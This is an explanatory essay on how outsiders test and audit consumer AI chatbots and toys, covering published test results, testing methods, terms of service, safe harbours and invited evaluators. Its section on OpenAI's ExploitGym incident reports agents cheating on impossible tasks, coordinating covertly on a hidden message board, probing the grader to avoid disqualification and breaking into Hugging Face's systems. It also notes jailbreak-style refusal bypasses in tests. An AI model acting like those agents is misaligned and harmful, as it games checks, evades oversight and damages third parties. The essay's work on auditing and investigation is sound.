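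*AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (Daily Voice, 2026) reports the results of PIRG's 2026 tests of seven toys. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo's plastic bunny, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although the company had told NBC News in December 2025 that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". The GoLabs panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Both the bunny's and the panda's filters became less reliable as the conversation went on. A robotic pet from Ropet took photographs of a researcher even in a mode that its maker says prevents this, and one such photograph is enough to disprove the maker's claim.

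Outsiders can check whether a company has fixed a problem by testing its product again. PIRG's second round of tests showed that one of the repairs by FoloToy and Alilo had held and the other hadn't. PIRG didn't need to know what either company had changed inside its product to see this. Other testers found similar problems. Common Sense Media (2026) judged 27% of the replies from the AI toys it tested unsuitable for children.

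Retailers then acted on the tests. On 23 November more than 150 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children, and within about ten days Amazon had begun removing them. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports PIRG's statement that Amazon had taken down dozens of toys that PIRG and NBC News had identified in testing. Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. However, the removals distinguished less finely between toys than the tests had. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that the campaign group Fairplay listed Miko among the brands Amazon removed. Miko says PIRG's report had credited it with the most consistent safeguards, and PIRG's researchers had noted that the Miko 3 robot was less likely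 than before to protest when they ended a conversation.

### Asking the same question again and again

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a single answer is only a sample of what the product might have replied. A tester can measure how much the answers vary by asking the same question, in the same words, in several new chats and saving each reply. Wang and colleagues asked each of their questions five times. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the chat window. On one common-sense test, GPT-5.4 had about 18 more disagreements per 100 comparisons in the chat window than through the API. A screenshot of one answer, good or bad, is therefore weaker evidence about an app than many people assume.

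The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff scored the answers to 22 of the questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated figures as current or gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Asking every day catches errors that come and go. To tell random variation from an update, a tester would also have to ask several times on the same day. If answers from the same day vary as much as answers from different days, there is no reason to suspect an update.

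Outsiders can also scale up by recruiting more testers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC organised 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, which asked the free consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. Journalists then assessed more than 3,000 responses (Security Management, *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*). They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses and sourcing problems in 31%. The EBU was still citing these figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

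The EBU (2025) also reported major accuracy problems in 20% of responses. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its responses, more than double the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing. The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, although the EBU and BBC warn against directly comparing that study with the combined results from all the broadcasters. All four products have changed a good deal since 2025, so the figures are now more useful as a baseline for a new round than as a description of what people use today.

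Outside tests can also reflect well on the companies. The American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. A question might be why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the falsehoods, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*.

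### Borrowed accounts and donated conversations

Testing with a new account doesn't show how a product responds to what it has learned about a user. In a crowdsourced test, volunteers send the same prompt from their own accounts and give researchers the reply, along with the date, their subscription plan and their memory setting. Some volunteers send the prompt twice, so that researchers can compare how much replies vary between people with how much they vary for the same person. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions gave different answers from the bare model to identical prompts because of personalisation.

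Some crowdsourced tests examine models rather than consumer products. In Chatbot Arena, the best-known example, visitors type a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The questions come from real people, but the models run without the apps' memory, age settings and filters.

In data donation, volunteers download their chat history, remove what they don't want to share and send the rest to researchers, who label the messages by a fixed scheme and count how often each label appears. No other outside method shows what people actually write over several months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* used logs from people who said chatbots had harmed them.

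*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected a much larger set, about a million conversations, by offering free access to ChatGPT's models to people who agreed to share their chats. But these volunteers used the researchers' own website, which reached the models through the API, so the conversations came from real users but not from the ChatGPT product.

A polling company could recruit a random panel of users and ask them to donate their chat histories. That would give a much fairer picture of ordinary use, although people with something painful in their chats might well refuse. The panel would still miss rare failures. If one user in 10,000 had received a particular dangerous reply, a panel of 1,000 would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including any of those users.

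### The API as a substitute

Manual testing is slow, so researchers keep returning to the API, even though Kirgis and colleagues and Wang and colleagues measured differences between it and the app. The API is a poor guide even for ranking products. Wang and colleagues ranked seven systems on each of nine tests, both through the API and in the chat window. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. On one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 percentage points through the API but scored slightly below it in the chat window.

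Adjusting the API's settings didn't make its results match the app's. The researchers varied the randomness of the output in eight combinations of model and test and saw no significant change in accuracy. Changing how much the models could reason made a difference in only one combination. Adding the system prompt made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the app's, but no closer in accuracy.

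The app and the API can also show users different sources. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) put the same shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through both. The API displayed a different mix of websites from the app, and the pattern of differences varied between the two companies. The researchers caution that the model configuration also differed between the app and the API, so they can't attribute the gap to the channel alone.

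Some safeguards exist only in the app. OpenAI has added a router that moves sensitive conversations to a model that reasons before it answers, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody can use a program to test this router at scale. It makes sense to search for failures through the API, which takes less work, and then reproduce them by hand in the app, but any published failure rate should come from the app.

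### Catching silent changes

Operators often update a product without announcing it. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou showed this early on in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2023). GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June of that year, though the model's name stayed the same. Testers still use the same basic method, sending a fixed set of prompts on a schedule and comparing each batch of answers with the first.

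Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a more sensitive version in *Model Equality Testing* (2025), which can also detect when a company serves a different model from the one it names. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, about ten times each, then uses a statistical test to check whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would produce. The researchers tested 31 services that sell access to Meta's openly available Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match the model Meta had released. A company may compress a model to save money, so a mismatch doesn't prove bad faith, but customers could not have known about the mismatch.

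No outsider has a reference copy of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A tester can only compare today's answers with last month's, which may show that something changed but not whether it was the model, the system prompt or a filter. Even that inference is unreliable if the operator is running an experiment that gives some users a different version, because two accounts could then get different answers on the same afternoon without any update. Wang and colleagues used the same network and subscription plan for every account at each company, but say this can't rule out hidden experiments. They have published a tool that monitors chat products continuously, though anyone who uses it has to check the operator's terms of service first.

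### From failures to frequencies

Suppose testers find that the invented app misses a crisis referral in 2% of conversations where a user says outright that they want to die, and in 30% where they only hint at it. How often does the app fail its users? The overall rate is an average, weighted by how common each kind of conversation is:

overall failure rate = *w*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub>

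Here *f* is the failure rate for each kind of conversation and *w* is its share of real use. If nine in ten users in crisis say so directly, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%. If only half do, it is 16%. Outsiders can estimate *f* by testing, but they have to guess *w* because the operator holds the logs. Two groups with identical test results could therefore publish figures that differ more than threefold because they guessed differently about how many users in crisis say so directly.

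The same problem affects every headline percentage in this field. For example, 41% of ChatGPT's responses to the prompts CCDH chose were harmful, but that figure doesn't measure how often teenagers' conversations with ChatGPT go badly, or even how often their conversations about self-harm do.

### Are the test prompts unfair?

Companies often object that testers use prompts ordinary people would never send, or set up tests artificially, as OpenAI did in response to Common Sense Media. The objection is correct about estimates of how often failures happen, for the reason just given, but it is a much weaker defence of the product. If a company promises that its app will alert parents to a crisis, and the app sends no alert in a clear case, the promise is false for that case, however rare it may be.

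The objection is strongest against tests in which researchers deliberately got round a refusal. The rise from 41% to 82% in CCDH's second study depends on such tricks. How much this matters depends on the trick. In the 2025 test, PBS reported, researchers only had to claim that the information was for a presentation or a friend, which a 13-year-old could easily think of. A child would be less likely to use an elaborate jailbreak copied from a hackers' forum, so testers should report the two kinds of trick separately.

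Comparing products can also show whether a test's prompts were unfair. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes how CCDH and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys in late 2025 and tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios about planning violence, such as a school shooting. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Security Management reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%. If the prompts had been too obscure for any chatbot to recognise the danger, Claude would have missed it too. The comparison shows that a company could have built a product that did better, though it doesn't show how many real users plan attacks.

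Unrepresentative prompts can also make a product look better than it is. Short, clearly worded scripts may well be easier for a chatbot to handle than the long, tangled conversations that people in trouble have. This could partly explain why the 17 chatbots in the scripted study looked so much better than those in the donated logs.

Even a rare kind of message can come from many people when a service is very large. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If one in 10,000 sent messages like Bridget's in a given week, that would be 90,000 people, and at a failure rate of 5%, 4,500 of them would get a bad reply. A company that considers a test unrepresentative could count how often each of the testers' categories occurs in its own logs and publish the shares without revealing any conversations.

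## What do companies permit, and what do they publish about it?

Companies control outside testing of their products mainly through their terms of service, which they write for ordinary customers but which an auditor must also accept to open an account. A company can also invite particular outsiders to test its products under separately negotiated terms. These invited evaluators see far more than other outsiders, but so far they have mostly studied catastrophic risks from advanced models, which have little to do with whether a chat app responds properly to a distressed teenager.

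### What ChatGPT's terms allow

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individual users of ChatGPT outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They contain no general ban on testing or criticising the product, but several clauses prohibit methods that outside testers rely on.

| What an auditor might want | What OpenAI's terms provide |
|---|---|
| To register as an imaginary 13-year-old | Users must give accurate and complete information when they register |
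| To borrow a volunteer's account | Users may not share their login details or make their account available to anyone else |
| To send thousands of prompts with a script and save the replies | Users may not extract data or output automatically |
| To get round a refusal or a message limit | Users may not bypass safety measures or rate limits |
| To find out what the hidden system prompt contains | Users may not try to discover the service's underlying components, which could include the prompt |
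| Protection for good-faith research | No statement found |
| An answer on whether OpenAI accepts external audits of ChatGPT | No statement found |

The last two rows describe the terms alone. OpenAI has other policies, including one for people who report security flaws.

An auditor who repeated CCDH's tests would probably break these terms just by registering as a 13-year-old. It is harder to tell whether the auditor would also break the rule on safety measures. Claiming that a question is for a school presentation can get round a refusal, but ordinary users do this too, and the terms don't define where persuasion becomes a bypass.

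Testers can't rely much on a company's tolerance of earlier tests. OpenAI, for example, states that it may later enforce a term it doesn't enforce now. A business or organisation must also cover OpenAI's costs, as far as the law permits, if its use of the service leads a third party to bring a claim against OpenAI. A small non-profit might hesitate to accept that risk for one study.

The terms are more helpful to researchers who collect donated conversations. Users keep their rights in what they type and own the replies, so OpenAI's terms generally allow a volunteer to share her downloaded chat history. OpenAI has separate business terms for its API and for ChatGPT Enterprise. Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT Enterprise, so their tests fell under a different contract from the one a teenager accepts.

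### The legal risks of an uninvited audit

The most immediate risk is a closed account. OpenAI may suspend or delete an account if the user breaks the terms, or if it decides that the use could cause risk or harm to anyone, including OpenAI itself. The user can appeal only to OpenAI's support team. For the auditor of the invented app, a suspension could wipe out three months of conversations built up to resemble a real teenager's. If the operator can link the auditor's accounts, it can quickly end the whole study.

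A company could also sue for breach of contract. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to private arbitration but let the company ask a court to stop unauthorised use or abuse of its services. Such lawsuits against researchers are rare, but even a defendant who gets one dismissed has to pay lawyers for months. CCDH has already faced one from X, formerly Twitter, which sued in 2023 over the group's research into hate speech on the platform. The research had involved collecting posts automatically, and X blamed CCDH for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish CCDH for its speech, and X appealed.

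American computer-misuse law is less of a threat to auditors than it was. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to use information doesn't break this law merely by using it for an improper purpose. That helps an auditor with an ordinary account, but the court left open whether a contract alone can set the limits of someone's access. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it is unclear whether a missing crisis referral counts as a security flaw.

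The remaining risk comes from copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. An exemption exists for security research. Researchers asked for a similar one to cover tests of AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour, but the government rejected the request in October 2024. The Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't change. Typing a cleverly worded prompt probably doesn't break this law even without an exemption, but a cautious university lawyer may not want to take the risk.

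### Safe harbours

A safe harbour would remove most of these risks, at least those that come from the company itself. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, summarises a 2024 proposal for one. Its researchers examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. Companies often blocked safety research through their terms or suspended people who reported flaws.

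Under the proposal, a company promises not to sue people who test its system in good faith (the legal part) and not to suspend their accounts (the technical part). Auditors need both, because a promise not to sue doesn't help much if they can no longer log in. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company's automated systems can't easily distinguish a researcher who asks about self-harm methods from a user who needs help or someone trying to get around the filters. One solution is to let universities or non-profits vouch for research accounts in advance.

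*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by many of the same researchers, addresses what happens after someone finds a flaw. It proposes standard flaw reports, reporting programmes that cover more than security and protect the people who report flaws, and a system for passing reports to every company affected. Such a system matters for consumer apps that rent their models. If the invented app gives a dangerous answer because of its supplier's model, other apps built on that model may give the same answer, and a report to one operator won't reach the rest.

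HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, has a standard *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it promises to exempt good-faith AI research, on a limited basis, from any conflicting restriction in its terms. The company also promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for getting past technical protections. If someone else takes legal action and the researcher asks, the company will take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith.

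The definition of good-faith research is broad enough for a consumer audit. It covers tests for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which includes safety failures such as a missing hotline number as well as security failures such as a stolen password. The research must be designed to avoid harm, and its results must be used mainly to make the system or its users safer. HackerOne lists withholding findings until someone pays as an example of conduct that may fall outside the definition.

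The statement would still leave gaps for the invented app. It protects only research that the auditor reports to the company while the programme is running, and it doesn't explicitly promise to keep an account open or to let the auditor publish. It also can't bind anyone else, so if the operator rents its model, the supplier could still object. An auditor who wants to test the whole product would then need the same promise from both companies.

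Brundage and colleagues want developers and lawmakers to create safe harbours for auditors too, but only for those who follow established good practice, so that the protection doesn't excuse careless work. This seems sensible for auditors who handle internal documents. But the same condition could exclude parents and journalists who test apps from the outside, and people like them have found many of the failures so far.

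### Who gets invited in

Bug bounties are open to the most people. A company pays outsiders who report flaws, usually in its software security. Some bounties now also cover model behaviour, but typically only the most dangerous kinds. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards against helping with biological or chemical weapons. A similar bounty would be a poor way to check the invented app's claim about crisis referrals, because it would pay for finding one striking failure but not for showing that the app worked in all of 30,000 conversations.

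Researcher programmes offer academics free credits or early access to models, but the company chooses who takes part. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models, often before release. These bodies concentrate on abilities that matter for national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

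Companies give the deepest access to evaluators with whom they have an agreement. The best-known is METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that assessed whether AI agents working inside those companies might escape the companies' control. The pilot did not assess the chatbots that all four offer to the public.

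METR's work with Anthropic shows most clearly what such agreements allow, because METR describes the terms when it publishes its findings. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating AI research. After seeing non-public material, METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about catastrophic risk. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an explanation of the differences.

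Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report, although people often cite the review as an example of deep access. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback.

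The result was still quite critical. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

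Anthropic had loosened its terms by then, too late for that review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

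Two METR reports from 5 November show how much that exception can matter. Anthropic gave METR the private version of its August report and extensive other internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers.

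Outsiders could therefore read all of the review for which METR had seen little, but not much of the evidence behind its better-informed assessment. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see from this where they have to trust METR, but they can't check whether it was right. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

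A similar bargain might work better for a consumer product. Much of what an auditor of the invented app would want to publish, such as the referral rate or the number of hours a filter was offline, would be of little use to a competitor. Such figures would embarrass the operator, but avoiding embarrassment is a much weaker reason for a redaction than protecting a training method.

But so far, few of these agreements deal with consumer harm. Anthropic's August risk report covers misaligned AI, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, but not everyday problems such as misleading answers. Someone with an employee's access to Anthropic could probably also find out how often Claude's crisis banner appears when it should, but METR's published reviews cover other questions.

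The scope may widen as more evaluators arrive. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, and with the consulting firm Accenture, whose work will include testing safeguards. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. For now, each company settles this with each evaluator.

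### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI then allowed two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the most detailed public account of an invited investigation. It describes the attack and the conditions under which the investigators worked.

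On 8 July OpenAI started experiments with ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. The experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. But an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs were impossible to break into through the specified flaw, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. One of them set up a message board inside a software store that OpenAI used internally. About 1,200 agents found it and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

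The agents quickly worked out how to produce the secret codes that would prove success. They also wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, so they tried to learn how the grading worked, which led them to Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet, and by the following afternoon agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI didn't discover the breach until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

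On 29 July OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had received, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, and whether the company's own inquiry and planned repairs were adequate.

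OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation therefore left out the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards during training, which began in May, and the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The report describes the agents' behaviour during that period in detail but contains very little about whether OpenAI could prevent it from happening again.

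The three investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days. During the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board and gave them the resulting 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the earlier set. Wijk and colleagues report that the return visits led them to expand and revise their findings significantly.

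They also checked whether the transcripts were complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The auditor of the invented app could do something similar by holding some conversations through ordinary accounts and then looking for them in the logs that the operator hands over. If several are missing, the logs are missing other users' conversations too.

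The investigators could not send prompts to the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done but couldn't change the circumstances to see whether it would do the same again. They had no direct access to the relevant data on OpenAI's systems and had to request what they needed, although they did speak in some depth with nine of the company's researchers.

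Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran most of the remaining 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues caught it making mistakes and uncritically adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. An auditor who has to search millions of private chats on an operator's premises could also end up relying on the operator's model to find the operator's failures. It would be safer to bring a second model from another company and compare the results.

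The investigators took no payment. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators say the report leaves out nothing important beyond what they mark in the text, such as some context about how the main model was trained and used. After OpenAI commented on the draft, they made corrections and adjusted its structure, emphasis and tone. These changes may well have improved the report, but readers can't compare the versions, whereas they can for METR's May review.

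Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the breach and say the incident didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California law. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* does name the security company CrowdStrike among the outside advisers who helped validate key findings, but Wijk and colleagues didn't see that report before publication and didn't check its claims.

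*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* describes the exercise as an excellent precedent. But one commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

METR's idea of a full investigation is closer to the commenter's. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should try to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. That could take weeks or months, though a narrower first inquiry can establish basic facts sooner. The six-day inquiry at OpenAI was of this narrower kind and was productive, but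 nobody has published the longer investigation.

### What companies disclose

Wijk and colleagues could describe the terms of their visit only because they had secured the right to do so at the outset. Most such contracts stay private, as Brundage and colleagues noted, so readers usually can't tell whether an evaluator chose not to discuss a subject or was not allowed to discuss it.

Anthropic says that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". A company could keep that promise by hiring an evaluator to test a new model for dangerous abilities, without letting anyone check a claim about its chat app.

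The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest comparison of what companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use it to score the developers of large AI models out of 100. The average score was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while the image company Midjourney and xAI, which makes Grok, each scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the drop in the average doesn't mean that every company became more secretive. The index covers only companies that develop models, so it would leave out the operator of a companion app that rents its model.

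Companies were especially secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release and the effects of that use. Without knowing how people use the models, outside testers can't turn the failure rates they measure into estimates of real harm.

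## Why do companies rarely say whether they accept audits?

OpenAI doesn't say in its terms whether outsiders may audit ChatGPT, and companies seldom explain why they leave this out. Some of their objections to audits are on record, mostly because trade groups had to give reasons when they opposed bills. Others appear in the conditions that companies set for invited evaluators. The legal worries are largely outsiders' inferences about what a cautious company lawyer would advise.

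### Reasons that companies and trade groups have given

The clearest stated objection to audits is cost. In July 2025 California was considering SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots that would have required regular independent audits. A coalition of trade groups, including TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued that audits and annual reports would cost the makers of general-purpose AI a lot without making users much safer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) records this objection and accepts that audits may cost money, but argues that they stop companies from "grading their own homework".

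The cost argument is weak for a company the size of Google but stronger for the maker of a small companion app, which might struggle to pay the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for even their lowest level of audit. The claim that audits do little for users is hard to test because so few audits have been done. Outside tests have at least led to some repairs, such as FoloToy's changes to its talking bear.

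Companies usually cite trade secrets and security as reasons to control what an evaluator publishes, which is different from refusing an audit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. Anthropic cited trade secrets when it redacted METR's evidence in November.

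A bill that the New York State Senate (2026) received in May offers one answer to both concerns. It would require the largest AI developers to hire an outside verifier each year and show it their unredacted documents. The verifier would publish a summary without trade secrets or anything that would endanger cybersecurity. The regulator and the attorney general could inspect the full report. The verifier would also check whether the developer's own redactions followed the law, which would make it harder to hide an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret.

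Security can also justify a short delay in publication. The invented app's operator could reasonably ask for a few weeks to repair its crisis filter before anyone publishes a way around it, but an unlimited delay would effectively let the operator block publication.

In 2025 The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI argued in court and in public that this would invade its users' privacy, but the court ordered it to hand them over with identifying details removed. That dispute wasn't about audits, but privacy is also a good reason to restrict an auditor's access to logs. It doesn't justify prohibiting test accounts, which contain no real user's messages.

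Companies also point to the lack of agreed criteria. OpenAI (2026) writes in its June policy agenda that audits of youth safety should rest on common standards that work across jurisdictions. The company also hopes its advice in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) will inform new standards. TechNet's coalition made a related complaint about SB 243's definitions, asking whether a chatbot that conducts mock job interviews would "meet a user's social needs".

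An operator has good reason to worry that an auditor will choose the standard after seeing the results. The auditor can avoid this by testing the operator against its own published claim, as the New York bill does by making each developer's safety framework the standard. OpenAI's September principles take a similar approach. Constantin reports that they define a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and ask that it state its conditions and limits. An auditor can check whether a company meets its own claims without common standards, though such standards would help people compare companies.

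### Legal risks that outsiders infer

An audit report could become evidence against the company that agreed to it. If the invented app's auditor found that the crisis filter failed in long conversations, a bereaved family could use the report to argue that the operator knew about the danger. The operator's lawyer might therefore prefer not to have the finding in writing.

No AI company appears to have cited fear of lawsuits as its reason for silence about audits, but trade groups have expressed a similar fear about chatbot laws in general. The July version of SB 243 let anyone injured by a violation sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. If 10,000 users each proved one violation, the operator would owe at least $10 million. TechNet's coalition objected that even a glitch in a required notice could expose an operator to lawsuits.

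Refusing an audit gives a company only limited protection, because a court can order it to hand over its internal test results and complaints. A good audit might help the company show that it had taken reasonable care. Lawmakers could also restrict who sees the full report. The May bill in New York would exempt verifiers' reports from the state's freedom of information law, though the attorney general could still read them and sue.

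Promising to accept audits carries its own legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and states have similar laws. If the invented app's operator advertised that it welcomed independent audits and then turned every auditor away, a regulator could treat the advertisement as deceptive. In a 2014 precedent from another industry, the FTC accused TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, of skipping more than 1,000 annual reviews it had promised to conduct. TRUSTe settled for $200,000.

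The operator could reduce this risk by making a narrower promise. For example, it could offer to consider applications from qualified auditors twice a year, list the claims they may test and commit to answering within 30 days. Saying nothing about audits doesn't remove the legal risk, because the operator's claim about crisis referrals is already a promise to users. Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, for instance, accuses the company of misleading parents.

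Companies may also say nothing about audits because their lawyers write the terms for millions of customers and nobody has ever asked them to include a paragraph for auditors. This is as much a guess as the legal explanations, but it would explain why companies with nothing to hide are silent too.

### The economics of silence

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that, under certain conditions, companies with good products will disclose their quality until only those with the worst products stay silent. Economists call this the unravelling argument.

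In a simple model, many companion apps have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each operator knows its own score and can prove it with a free audit. Parents pay an amount equal to the score they expect. If every operator stayed silent, parents would expect the average, 50, so every app scoring above 50 would gain by revealing its score. The remaining silent apps would average 25, so those scoring above 25 would also gain by revealing theirs. The same reasoning repeats until every app scoring above zero has a reason to disclose.

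The result changes if the audit costs money. Suppose it costs 20, in the same units as the score, and let *t* be the score at which an operator gains equally from disclosure and silence. If it discloses, it receives *t* − 20. If it stays silent, parents group it with all the other apps between 0 and *t*, which average *t*/2. So:

*t* − 20 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 40.

Operators of apps that score below 40 stay silent, and parents value each of those apps at 20. The operator of an app that scores 39 stays silent, like the operator of one that scores 3, because proving the app's quality would leave 19 after the cost of the audit instead of 20. The threshold is always twice the cost, so no operator discloses when an audit costs 50 or more. Legal worries also add to the cost. If fear of lawsuits added 15, the threshold would rise from 40 to 70, and most operators would stay silent.

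This calculation assumes that parents draw the right conclusion from silence, which people often fail to do. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the other had to guess it. The first player earned more for higher guesses, and the second for more accurate ones. Players tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones, but many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. Repeated feedback made them more sceptical.

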